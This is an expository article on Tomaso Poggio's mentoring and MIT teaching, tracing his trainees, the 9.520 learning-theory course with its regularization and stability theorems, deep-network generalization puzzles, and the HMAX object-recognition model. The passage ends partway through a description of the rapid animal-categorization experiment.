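# Tomaso Poggio's influence through his students, postdocs and MIT learning theory course

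## Poggio's research group and how people were trained in it

Tomaso Poggio is an Italian physicist, born in Genoa in 1947, who studies how brains and machines see and learn. He has run a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1981. Its doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate) have gone into neuroscience, statistics, genomics, finance and the computer industry. The McGovern Institute, the MIT brain research institute where he is a founding member, describes some of the people he mentored as among today's leaders in the science and engineering of intelligence. How much he influenced their work depends on what each of them did in the group, and with whom.

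The fullest account is Poggio's own. *Tomaso A. Poggio* (Poggio, 2014), his chapter in a Society for Neuroscience series of autobiographies, describes his teachers, students and work habits up to about 2013. It is based on his recollections, and he says in it that written histories of science inevitably deform what happened.

### From Genoa to MIT

Poggio earned his physics degree at the University of Genoa in 1971. His advisor, Antonio Borsellino, was a particle physicist who had turned to biophysics. Poggio's thesis was about storing information with light, and one chapter showed that the mathematics of holograms matched that of a model of how insects see motion. Werner Reichardt, who had developed the model, was a friend of Borsellino's and directed a new Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Poggio stayed there for ten years after Borsellino sent him for a two-week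 visit.

Reichardt's team held a fly in place, measured the force with which it tried to turn, and moved the scene around it to match, so that the fly steered a simulated flight. Reichardt and Poggio used such experiments to derive equations that could predict the path of one free fly chasing another. These years convinced Poggio that theory becomes unproductive without experiments closely tied to it, and he later worked hard to persuade physiologists to test his group's models.

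In 1976 Poggio spent three months at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with David Marr, who was developing a theory of vision. In a 1977 paper, they argued that a complex system needs explaining at several levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the hardware level describes the physical parts that carry it out. Their work on depth perception illustrates these levels. The problem is to find which point in the left eye's image matches which point in the right eye's. Their procedure was a network of units that excite and inhibit one another until they settle on a match. The hardware could be neurons or a computer. The network could match pairs of random-dot pictures that contain no recognizable object, which showed that matching does not require recognizing anything first.

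The levels of analysis that Marr's book *Vision* made famous began in research on the fly. In 1976, Reichardt and Poggio had already distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour, and Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio thinks Marr was right, but regrets the loss of the older argument that all levels should be studied at once because findings at one help researchers ask the right questions at another. He has since added learning as a fourth level, according to the notes to the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*.

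Marr died of leukaemia in 1980, the year Poggio decided to move to MIT. Poggio arrived in 1981 as a tenured associate professor, with offices in both the psychology department and the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He and Ellen Hildreth, a former student of Marr's, started a Center for Biological Information Processing. He later led the Center for Biological and Computational Learning (CBCL), founded in 1992, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM).

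### Vision and learning as ill-posed problems

By his own account, Poggio's first three years at MIT were productive but lacked a big idea. He found one on a trip back to Genoa, where the biophysicist Vincent Torre introduced him to Mario Bertero, who worked on inverse problems.

Poggio and Torre (1984), in *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, described early vision as "inverse optics". Optics determines the one image that a given scene and light source produce. Vision is an inverse problem because it works back from effect to cause, recovering the scene from a flat image that many scenes could have produced. An oval patch, for example, may be a round plate seen at a slant or an oval plate seen face on. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when it has no solution, has more than one, or has one that changes greatly when the data change slightly.

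Regularization addresses this problem by adding a constraint that the data do not supply. For example, one can choose the smoothest of the surfaces that fit the image reasonably well. *Computational vision and regularization theory* (Poggio, Torre and Koch, 1985) treated tasks such as finding edges and judging distance as regularization problems. Several existing algorithms for motion and shading were already forms of regularization, so the novelty lay mainly in recognizing what they had in common. The smoothness constraint fails at the edges of objects, where distance changes abruptly. José Marroquin, a student of both Poggio and Sanjoy Mitter, worked on a probabilistic method that allows for such breaks, but the group found it brittle and sensitive to the choice of parameters.

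Poggio moved from vision to learning through his work with Anya Hurlbert, a doctoral student who studied colour. When light falls on a surface, the amount that reaches the eye depends on both the brightness of that light and the surface's reflectance, the share of light it reflects. The two are multiplied together, so reflectance cannot be determined from the light reaching the eye alone. People nonetheless see a tomato as much the same red at noon and under a lamp. Poggio asked whether a machine could learn to do this from examples, and he and Hurlbert trained a simple program on images paired with the true reflectances. It did reasonably well on toy problems, and arrived at a filter very similar to one that Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, had designed by hand.

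Learning then began to look like an ill-posed problem too, perhaps the extreme case. Infinitely many curves pass through the same five dots but differ between them. To predict a sixth dot, a learner needs a reason to prefer one curve, and smoothness can again provide it. Poggio and Federico Girosi worked this out in a 1989 memo, which was still Poggio's most cited publication in 2014. The argument became part of his graduate course on statistical learning theory.

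### How the group worked

Until about 2005 the group had two informal halves, one studying the brain and the other working on computer science and applications of machine learning. Poggio was sometimes the only link between them. He describes the atmosphere at CBCL around 2000 as a mixture of heavy mathematics, "even if not always correct", hostility to Bayesian statistics and complete indifference to neuroscience. He ended the division after Lior Wolf, a postdoc on the computing side, told him that HMAX, the group's brain-based model of object recognition, was performing comparably to engineered systems.

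Much of the mathematics came from Genoa. Torre, like Poggio, had studied under Borsellino. Torre's student Alessandro Verri came to MIT as a postdoc and tried to extend regularization to constraints on shape. Verri's student Girosi followed, and Poggio calls him the better and more careful mathematician of the two of them. Torre taught Poggio biophysics and led him to inverse problems, so it would be odd to count either Torre or Girosi simply as a product of Poggio's teaching.

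Students also met people from outside the group. One visitor was Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had by then turned to studying the brain. His visit started a custom of "Crick dinners", where all the students ate with a well-known scientist. The custom lasted about ten years. Guests included the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, the mathematician Steve Smale, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and, in time, former students such as Hurlbert.

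By Poggio's account, Sayan Mukherjee came to CBCL for a summer job with bad references from his previous employer. Poggio and Girosi debated the risk and took him. He became a graduate student in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences but refused to have anything to do with neuroscience. Poggio tried to interest him in computer vision and failed. As a last resort, he took him to see Jill Mesirov, who was working on the Human Genome Project at the Whitehead Institute, and there Mukherjee found his subject. The publications support this account. By the end of 1999 Mukherjee, Mesirov and Poggio had co-written a paper on classifying gene-activity data, and in 2002 all three contributed to a paper in *Nature* on predicting the outcome of childhood brain tumours.

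Students could choose their own direction, although in this case the supervisor had first tried twice to choose it. Others found their own direction more easily. Kah-Kay Sung decided on his own to work on finding faces in photographs, and the group continued that line of research for decades. Max Riesenhuber, however, received a specific task. He was to simulate a small layered network and test whether it reproduced the behaviour of certain cells in the monkey brain.

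Training in the group sometimes overlapped with business. Jim Hutchinson, a doctoral student who wanted to apply machine learning to finance, helped Poggio advise a trading unit of Citicorp, and the two set up a partnership with a third man while Hutchinson was still a student. Poggio saw the conflict of interest and asked the laboratory's director, Patrick Winston, what to do. Winston suggested adding a thesis co-advisor, and they found one. The firm eventually managed almost a billion dollars, and closed after Lehman Brothers, its broker for European trading, went bankrupt.

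The group divided the work of proving theorems unusually well. For more than a year, Poggio worked with Mukherjee, Ryan Rifkin and Partha Niyogi on the conditions under which a learned rule holds for new data. Poggio would state a theorem and half prove it, Mukherjee would find a way to finish the proof, and Rifkin would show that it was wrong, usually with a counterexample. Once a few results had survived, Niyogi distilled them.

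### Christof Koch and the biophysics of computation

Christof Koch was Poggio's first graduate student and the only one in Germany. He started in Tübingen as a technical assistant, writing a program to record the flight paths of flies in three dimensions, and then began a thesis on what nerve cells can compute. Poggio held no professorship at the University of Tübingen, so Valentin Braitenberg, another director at the Max Planck Institute, agreed to be Koch's official advisor. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Christof Koch*, which records his 1982 doctorate, therefore lists only Braitenberg as his advisor.

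Joint publications support Poggio's version. Poggio and Koch released the thesis's central result in an MIT memo, *Nonlinear Interactions in a Dendritic Tree* (1981), a year before the degree. Koch, Poggio and Torre published a fuller version under the same title in 1983. According to the acknowledgements, the research was done both in Tübingen and at MIT.

Koch and Poggio asked how much a single nerve cell can do. A neuron receives signals at contacts called synapses, most of them on its branching fibres, the dendrites. In the classic model of McCulloch and Pitts, the cell adds up the excitatory and inhibitory signals and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Koch and Poggio studied a kind of inhibition that does not fit this model. In *Synapses that Compute Motion*, Poggio and Koch (1987) explain it by comparing synapses to valves on water pipes. An excitatory synapse opens a pipe at higher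 pressure than the cell, so water flows in. Ordinary inhibition opens a pipe at lower pressure, so water flows out. A "silent" or "shunting" synapse opens a pipe at the cell's resting pressure. Nothing flows if the cell is at rest, but if a nearby excitatory valve has just raised the pressure, the extra water escapes through this pipe.

A small circuit puts numbers on this. Measure voltages from the cell's resting level. Let g_0 be the conductance of the resting membrane (how easily current passes through it), g_e the conductance that the excitatory synapse opens, g_i the conductance that the shunting synapse opens, and E the voltage towards which excitation drives the cell. The shunt drives the cell towards zero. When the currents balance, g_0·V + g_e·(V − E) + g_i·V = 0, and therefore

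V = g_e·E / (g_0 + g_e + g_i)

If E = 60 millivolts and g_0 = g_e = 1, the cell's voltage rises by 60/2 = 30 millivolts with the shunt closed (g_i = 0) and by 60/10 = 6 millivolts with it wide open (g_i = 8). Poggio and Koch used 80 millivolts in their simulation, which would give 40 and 8 here, the same fivefold reduction. Without excitation, V is zero whatever the value of g_i. The shunt therefore divides the response, whereas ordinary inhibition roughly subtracts from it. The pair of synapses behaves like a logical AND-NOT gate, with a strong output only when excitation is present and inhibition is absent.

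Koch's research was mainly about finding the conditions under which the veto works. Koch and colleagues simulated a ganglion cell from a cat's retina, one of the cells that send the eye's signals to the brain. For the veto to work, the shunting conductance had to reach about 50 nanosiemens or more, overlap in time with the excitation, and lie on the direct path from the excited spot to the cell body. In later simulations, a shunt 20 or 30 micrometres behind the excited spot lost most of its effect, and one on a neighbouring branch did almost nothing. Because the effect is so local, one dendritic tree might carry out hundreds of such operations independently. Poggio and Koch compared the neuron in their model to a chip and the neuron in the older model to a single transistor.

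The test case was motion detection. Horace Barlow and Bill Levick had found in the 1960s that some ganglion cells in the rabbit's retina respond to movement in one direction but not in the opposite one. They suggested that inhibition arrives after a delay, too late to stop the excitation when a spot moves in the preferred direction but in time to cancel it when the spot moves the other way. In 1978 Torre and Poggio proposed the shunting synapse as the mechanism. By 1987 recordings from inside such cells in turtles and bullfrogs had revealed the silent input that the proposal required, and drugs that block the inhibitory transmitter GABA had made the cells respond to both directions.

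Three decades later, Jain, Murphy-Baum and colleagues (2020) provided much finer evidence in *The functional organization of excitation and inhibition in the dendrites* by imaging calcium signals in single dendrites of these ganglion cells in the mouse. Inhibition shaped the response separately within stretches of less than 10 micrometres. When the team destroyed a few of the cells that supply the inhibition, some stretches of a dendrite lost their preference for direction while others on the same branch kept it. Calcium signals are more confined than voltage, so the electrical units may be larger, but the results support the local veto well. The original scheme needed one amendment, because the inhibition already carries information about direction when it reaches the ganglion cell. The neurons that deliver it, the starburst amacrine cells, are themselves sensitive to direction. In 1987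 Poggio and Koch had mentioned computation in the starburst cell as a possibility, but among the models they thought less likely.

After his doctorate, Koch followed Poggio to MIT on a fellowship that Reichardt had helped him get. He stayed four years, according to CARTA's biographical page, *Christof Koch*. He also worked on Poggio's new theme there. In *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision*, Poggio and Koch (1985) proposed analogue electrical networks that would carry out regularization in hardware. The physicist John Hopfield came for a sabbatical in 1985, and Poggio put him in an office with Koch. Back at the California Institute of Technology, Hopfield started a programme in computation and neural systems, and Koch was its first hire. Koch later became chief scientist and then president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. Since 2021 he has been a Meritorious Investigator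 there and chief scientist of the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, according to the publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe's author page, *Christof Koch*.

### The other trainees

No official register of the group covers all its years. The longest list is the *Tomaso A. Poggio* page on Neurotree, an academic family tree that its users edit. It lists 21 graduate students and 16 postdocs, with Koch and Thomas Serre in both groups. Compared with Poggio's chapter, the list is a fair guide but has gaps. It omits Sung, Hutchinson and Constantine Papageorgiou, who wrote a thesis on detecting objects in images. It also lists Tony Ezzat and Minjoon Kouh as research scientists, although Poggio refers to Ezzat's doctoral work and Kouh's thesis.

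| Person | Role in the group | Field | Support for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anya Hurlbert | Doctoral student (1989) | Colour vision | Neurotree and Poggio agree |
| Partha Niyogi | Doctoral student (1995) | Learning theory | Both agree; worked mainly with Girosi |
| Max Riesenhuber | Doctoral student (2000) | Models of visual cortex | Both agree |
| Sayan Mukherjee | Doctoral student (2001) | Statistics, genomics | Both agree |
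| Gene Yeo | Doctoral student (2004) | Genomics | Both agree |
| Pawan Sinha | Doctoral student | Perception of faces and objects | Neurotree only; Poggio mentions his ideas, not his status |
| Gabriel Kreiman | Postdoc | Reading object identity from neural recordings | Neurotree; Poggio has him among "students and postdoctoral fellows" |
| Shimon Edelman | Postdoc | Object recognition | Both agree |
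| Alessandro Verri | Postdoc | Mathematics of vision | Both agree |
| Manfred Fahle | Visitor on sabbatical | Fine visual acuity | Poggio; Neurotree has him as a collaborator |

Even among people whose role in the group is certain, working relationships with Poggio varied. Hurlbert brought the problem of colour to Poggio and kept explaining it to him. Sinha supplied the image templates from which the group built its pedestrian detector. Kreiman analysed recordings that Chou Hung and James DiCarlo had made from monkeys, in a study that Poggio planned and funded. Poggio describes Amnon Shashua, who later founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, as a very independent student and postdoc who worked on the geometry of vision. The two dealt with each other more over business than research, which Poggio suggests may be because he found geometry hard to understand.

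Niyogi's training is the hardest to credit to any one person. He was formally Poggio's student but did most of his doctoral work with Girosi. He left for AT&T in 1997 and then joined the computer science and statistics faculty in Chicago, where he gained early tenure. He worked most closely with Poggio after leaving MIT. Poggio writes that his former student was then his guide in many questions of science and mathematics, until Niyogi's death in 2010.

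## The MIT course on statistical learning theory

People could also learn Poggio's approach without joining his group, by taking his MIT graduate course, 9.520. It covers statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule inferred from examples will also hold for new cases. On the course's Fall 2026 page, MIT's *Statistical Learning Theory and Applications*, the teachers date it to 1992 and call it probably the oldest continuously running machine learning course at MIT. Poggio still teaches it, now with Lorenzo Rosasco and Pierfrancesco Beneventano. MIT's course pages give no enrolment figures. People elsewhere could follow the course through published notes and the lecture videos in the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *MIT Course 9.520* (2015).

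### Regularization with kernels

One method has a place in every syllabus from 2001 to 2026. Poggio and Smale (2003), in *The Mathematics of Learning*, a paper on the course's reading list, present it as a key algorithm of the theory. Suppose there are n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i. The learner looks for the function f that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

The sum measures how badly f fits the examples. The regularization term λ‖f‖² penalizes the size, or norm, of f, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm comes from a kernel K(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, functions that vary sharply have large norms, so the penalty favours smooth ones.

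Although the search covers infinitely many functions, the solution always has the form

f(x) = Σ c_i K(x, x_i)

The prediction at x is thus a weighted sum of its similarities to the examples. To see why, split any candidate into a sum of this form and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder is zero at every example, so it cannot improve the fit, but it adds to the norm. The best function therefore has no remainder, and the learner only has to find n weights. Now let K also stand for the table of similarities between the examples, and y for the list of labels. The fitted values are Kc and the squared norm is cᵀKc. Setting the derivative to zero gives

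c = (K + λnI)⁻¹y

where I is the identity matrix. Solving n linear equations is enough to train the system.

Take two examples, at the inputs 0 and 1, and the kernel K = exp(−(x − x′)²). Each input has similarity 1 to itself and e⁻¹, about 0.37, to the other. If the labels are 1 and −1, the weights are equal and opposite, and f(0) = 0.63/(0.63 + λn). Halfway between the two examples the prediction is 0. Changing the second label to 1 moves that prediction by an amount that depends on λn:

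| λn | f(0), labels 1 and −1 | f(0.5), labels 1 and −1 | f(0.5), labels 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.66 |

With more regularization, the result fits the data less closely and is more stable. The flatter curve also has a smaller norm, as intended. With λ = 0, the squared norm is 3.16 for the curve through 1 and −1 and 1.46 for the flatter curve through 1 and 1.

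Replacing the squared error with a different loss gives the support vector machine, a classifier that Vladimir Vapnik and his team developed at AT&T Bell Labs. Its loss is zero for any example that lies clearly on the correct side of the boundary, so many of the weights are zero and the remaining examples, the support vectors, determine f. Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio (2000) put both methods in one framework in *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines*. Vapnik's theory provided a justification for learning from a finite number of examples, which classical regularization had lacked. Girosi had invited Vapnik to MIT and, by Poggio's account, explained the function spaces behind kernels to him over lunch.

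### The stability theorem

Around 2000, Poggio noticed that he was giving his class two reasons for regularization. One was that learning is an ill-posed problem and regularization makes its solution stable. The other was that regularization helps a learned function generalize, meaning that it performs about as well on new data as on the training examples. He began to wonder whether stability and generalization were equivalent. The idea appealed to him partly as a description of science, in which a theory that predicts well should change little when new data arrive.

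Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff had already derived guarantees of generalization from uniform stability, which requires that changing one training example barely alter the loss at any point, whatever the training set. The kernel method meets this requirement. If the labels are bounded, the loss changes by at most a constant divided by λn. Poggio had reviewed their paper favourably. Uniform stability is too strict to be equivalent to generalization, however, because some algorithms generalize well without it.

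He looked for a weaker one with Rifkin, Mukherjee and Niyogi. After the year of failed proofs described earlier, they published the result in *Nature* in 2004 as *General Conditions for Predictivity in Learning Theory*. *Statistical Learning* (Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues, 2004) is the longer version, and its subtitle summarizes the theorem.

Let f_S be the function learned from a training set S, and f_S,i the function learned after leaving out example z_i. Write V(f, z) for the loss of f on z. An algorithm has leave-one-out stability if

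|V(f_S, z_i) − V(f_S,i, z_i)| → 0 in probability as n grows

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss is bounded, and that the order of the examples does not matter. It has two parts:

- Any algorithm generalizes if it has leave-one-out stability and if leaving out one example also changes its average training error and its expected error by amounts that shrink to zero.
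- For empirical risk minimization, which picks the function with the lowest average training error from a fixed class, leave-one-out stability is necessary and sufficient for consistency. Consistency means that the error on new data approaches the lowest that the class allows. Both properties must hold uniformly over all distributions that the examples might come from.

A program that memorizes its training examples and answers at random elsewhere is unstable under this definition, because its loss on z_i is zero if it trained on z_i and large otherwise. It also does not generalize.

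Poggio sums up the theorem as "Stability is necessary and sufficient for predictability!" That is exact only for empirical risk minimization, because other learning rules can generalize without being stable. For example, a rule for coin tosses could always predict heads after an even number of examples and always predict tails after an odd number. With a fair coin, it is wrong about half the time on both old and new tosses, so it generalizes in the technical sense, but it is unstable because leaving out one example reverses every prediction.

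Poggio is proud of the result but writes that it was "pretty much ignored by the scientific community". Specialists did notice it. The best-known critique of classical learning theory, published in 2016, cites the *Nature* paper among the existing approaches to generalization.

### What the course added and dropped

The course covered stability before the topic appeared in *Nature*. In 2001 the course was called *Networks for Learning*, and its lecture summaries on MIT OpenCourseWare are based on regularization and on the theory of Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A central quantity in that theory is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class of functions can give every possible pattern of labels. If it is small compared with the number of examples, functions from the class generalize. The 2003 syllabus adds three classes on stability.

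| Syllabus | Main additions | Dropped or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stability | Separate classes on neuroscience and finance |
| 2009 | Sparsity, manifold regularization, Bayesian methods, visual neuroscience | Separate classes on boosting, text and bioinformatics |
| 2015 | Optimization methods, deep networks | Bayesian methods, no longer in the course description |
| 2026 | A full half on neural networks, including language models and AI agents | Visual cortex, manifold learning, problem sets |

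The 2003 MIT syllabus had no neuroscience, which fits Poggio's description of the group's mood at the time. By 2009, when he had merged the group's two halves, the syllabus had two classes on vision in the brain and four on Bayesian ideas, to which the group had been hostile a few years before. It had also added manifold regularization, which uses the shape of the data, including unlabelled data, as an extra constraint.

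According to MIT's description, the 2015 course presented support vector machines as one of the "classic approaches" and ended with deep networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units. The teachers connected these layers to kernel machines and the visual cortex. According to the 2016 description, the course would include new theorems on what deep networks can do that shallow ones cannot. Ten years later, support vector machines share one line of the topic list with kernel methods. Students now attend classes on pretraining language models and on agents, and earn most of their marks through a research project.

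### The teachers

Poggio taught only three of the 25 classes in 2003 by himself. Mukherjee, who had finished his doctorate two years earlier, taught or co-taught eleven. Rifkin taught least squares and support vector machines, and Alexander Rakhlin, another student from the group, introduced the topic of stability. The same four ran the course in 2004, according to MIT. Rifkin was still teaching in 2009, when the reading list included his paper defending a simple method for classifying data into more than two categories. Mukherjee continued his work in statistics and genomics at Duke University. Rakhlin returned to 9.520 as an instructor in 2018, according to MIT's page for that year. Charlie Frogner taught the Bayesian interpretation of regularization in 2009 and was still an instructor in 2014, according to MIT.

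Of the co-teachers, Rosasco has been involved the longest. He taught or shared seven classes in 2009, and he and Poggio have been turning the course notes into a book, *Machine Learning: a Regularization Approach*. The 2016 course page links to a graduate machine learning course at the University of Genoa and to Rosasco's introductory notes for it. Ideas moved in both directions between Genoa and MIT, as people had since the 1980s. One of Rosasco's 2009 classes, for example, covered spectral regularization, a subject on which he had written with Verri, Poggio's former postdoc from Genoa.

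In 2015, students could also spread the material through their course projects by writing or improving a Wikipedia article or adding code to an open-source library. Former members returned as guests. In 2009, Niyogi lectured on geometry and Girosi on forecasting populations. Benjamin Recht, who later helped write the critique mentioned above, was also a guest that year.

### Networks that fit random labels

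*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the classical theory could explain the success of deep networks. Chiyuan Zhang, the first author, came from Poggio's group and did the work as an intern at Google Brain. The team replaced the correct labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard image-recognition networks on them with the same settings as before. They expected training to slow down substantially or fail because there was nothing left to learn.

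It did neither. These are the results on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, without added regularization:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
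| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels, and they began to do so sooner than with real images and random labels.

The theory cannot easily explain why the same network generalizes well when trained on true labels and not at all when trained on random ones. Neither the VC dimension nor Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, can guarantee generalization for a class that can match any labelling. Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm that does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain the difference either.

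Added regularization did not account for the difference either. Penalizing large weights and randomly cropping the training images raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but too small to explain its success. Zhang and colleagues found that even Gaussian kernel methods could generalize well on small data sets without regularization (λ = 0). They pointed out that in linear models the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, settles on a solution with a small norm even without an added penalty. The 9.520 syllabus now covers such implicit regularization. Zhang and colleagues did not think it explained why some network designs generalize better than others.

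The 2004 theorem is consistent with the experiment but offers little help. If a network fits every training example perfectly, its loss on each example z_i is zero. Leave-one-out stability then depends only on whether a network trained without z_i gets z_i right, which is another way of measuring test error. Zhang and colleagues also noted that the weakest form of stability is equivalent to generalization, and that researchers had found it hard to use.

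### Compositional sparsity

Poggio's reply starts from the tasks that networks learn. In *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), he, Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Rosasco and two others studied functions built from simple parts, as in a tree where each node combines two inputs. The "curse of dimensionality" is the exponential growth in the resources a learner may need as the number of inputs rises. To approximate a moderately smooth function of d inputs with an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters. If the function has a tree structure, a deep network with the same structure needs on the order of dε⁻². With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network may need 100 million parameters, while the deep network needs 800.

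Poggio and Maia Fraser, in *Compositional sparsity of learnable functions* (2024), conjectured that such structure is nearly universal. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Position*. They call a function compositionally sparse if it is composed of parts that each depend on a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in d. They show that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property by writing out the run of the program as a circuit of logic gates, each with only a few inputs. The circuit is not much larger than the running time. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (2025), which lists OpenAI's model GPT-5 as a co-author, Poggio replaces each gate with a tiny neural network. This gives a deep network of manageable size for any such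 function, at any chosen precision.

This theorem's breadth limits what it explains. It establishes that a suitable network exists, but not whether training will find it. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, who showed in 1986 that if one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, some functions that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn from examples of their inputs and outputs. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps make learning feasible, and conjecture that this is why step-by-step reasoning helps language models. Sparsity alone also doesn't solve the puzzle of the random labels, because a list of 50,000 random labels is easy to compute by looking each one up.

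Earlier guarantees for compositional functions applied only to networks with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most modern ones. The newest version of the theory, *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco, Poggio and colleagues, 2026), limits the size of the weights instead of their number, by capping the product of the layers' norms. The number of examples needed then grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each part of the function, not with the total number of inputs, however wide the network is. This returns the theory to the norm in the course's central formula. In principle, random labels could require a larger norm than true ones, just as the labels 1 and −1 required a larger norm than 1 and 1 in the example above. But the guarantee is for networks that stay under the cap, and it remains to be shown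 that ordinary training keeps them there on real tasks.

Other researchers have supported the part of the argument about representation. The statisticians Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler, and later Johannes Schmidt-Hieber, proved that deep networks can learn compositional functions at rates that depend on the size of the parts. The explanation of generalization has less support. Zhang and colleagues reissued their paper in 2021 with the word "(Still)" in the title, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues against the idea that networks in effect choose from a simple class of functions, because a simple class could not have fitted the random labels. This general objection also applies to Poggio's account unless the theory can explain why training finds sparse solutions for real labels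 but memorizes random ones.

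## Brain-based models of vision and the research centre that followed

While the course taught the mathematics of learning, the other half of Poggio's group was building a model of how people and monkeys recognize objects. The model, which Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999, covers the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. The psychologist Mike Tarr named it HMAX, for "Hierarchical Model and X", in a commentary on the paper. According to Riesenhuber's laboratory, Maxlab at Georgetown University, the name stuck because nobody had thought of a better one beforehand.

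### How HMAX works

In 1990 Poggio and Edelman built a network that recognized objects shaped like bent paperclips by comparing them with stored views. Poggio then repeatedly urged the physiologist Nikos Logothetis to look for something similar in monkeys, until he did. Logothetis found cells high in the ventral stream that responded to one view of a paperclip the monkey had learned, and hardly at all to other paperclips. The cells kept responding when the paperclip moved or changed size, although the monkey had trained on it at only one size and position. A model of these cells therefore had to be selective for shape but tolerant of changes in position and size.

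HMAX achieves this by alternating two operations. "Simple" (S) units respond to a particular pattern, and "complex" (C) units take the maximum over several S units. The names come from cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a bar at one angle in one place, and a complex cell responds to the same bar anywhere in a somewhat larger area. The 1999 model has five layers:

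1. S1 units respond to edges and bars at four orientations, in many sizes and at every position.
2. Each C1 unit takes the strongest response among S1 units with the same orientation but different positions and sizes.
3. S2 units respond to combinations of C1 units, such as a vertical and a horizontal bar in the same place.
4. C2 units take the maximum again, over a much larger area.
5. View-tuned units compare the pattern of C2 responses with the pattern that one view of one object produced.

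An S unit with stored pattern w and inputs x responds, in the model's later version, with

y = exp(−Σ (w_j − x_j)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how exact the match must be. Suppose a unit prefers two inputs of 1 and σ is 0.5. It responds with 1 when both bars are present, with 0.14 when one is missing and with 0.02 when both are.

For the C units, Riesenhuber and Poggio had to choose between taking the maximum of their inputs and adding them up. Suppose three S units are tuned to the same feature in three places and respond with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The maximum is 0.9 and the sum is 1.2. If clutter near the object raises the responses to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the maximum is still 0.9 but the sum rises to 2.0. A large sum might therefore mean one good match or several poor ones. The sum also grows with the size of the object, because a larger object excites more of the inputs.

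Poggio took the idea from computer vision. His group's face detector slid a window across the picture and classified each position in turn, which seemed an unlikely way for a brain to work. While running on a beach in California, he realised that the cortex could do the equivalent by taking a maximum over larger and larger neighbourhoods. He had first worked on such hierarchies in the 1980s, when he was trying to disprove them.

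Riesenhuber tested 21 view-tuned units, each with its own paperclip, against 60 other paperclips. On average, a unit responded more strongly to its own paperclip than to the others over a range of 31 degrees of rotation, 4.6 degrees of visual angle in position and 2.1 octaves in size (an octave is a doubling). The ranges for the monkey cells were about 42 degrees, 4 degrees and 2 octaves, though the monkeys had seen each training view rocking back and forth, which probably helped with rotation. The model had more trouble with clutter. It recognized its paperclip next to a second one only 40% of the time with ten C2 features, but 90% of the time with 256 available.

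Real neurons need not compute an exact maximum. A weighted average comes close if stronger inputs get much larger weights:

c = Σ s_j exp(p·s_j) / Σ exp(p·s_k)

With p = 0, the formula gives the plain average, which is 0.40 for the first three responses above. With p = 10, it gives 0.90, or 0.88 after clutter is added. The formula requires division, and the shunting inhibition that Koch and Poggio had studied divides one signal by another. In his thesis, Kouh worked out how similar circuits could carry out both of HMAX's operations. Poggio persuaded David Ferster and Ilan Lampl to record from complex cells in cats, and some of those cells behaved roughly like a maximum operation.

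### The animal test

Thomas Serre, then a doctoral student, enlarged the model to about ten million units and let its middle layers learn by storing fragments of unlabelled natural photographs. Only the top of the model needed labelled examples, and it used almost the same regularized kernel method that the course taught. Each S4 unit stored one training picture, and the unit's bell-shaped response served as the kernel.

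Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, compared this model with 24 people at detecting animals in photographs. They used 1,200 greyscale photographs, half of them with an animal, ranging from close-up heads to small animals in a landscape. Each photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 30 and a mask of random noise for 80. People then pressed a key to say whether they had seen an animal. The mask was meant to cut off feedback from higher visual areas, because the model has no such feedback. The team trained the model on a random half of the photographs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

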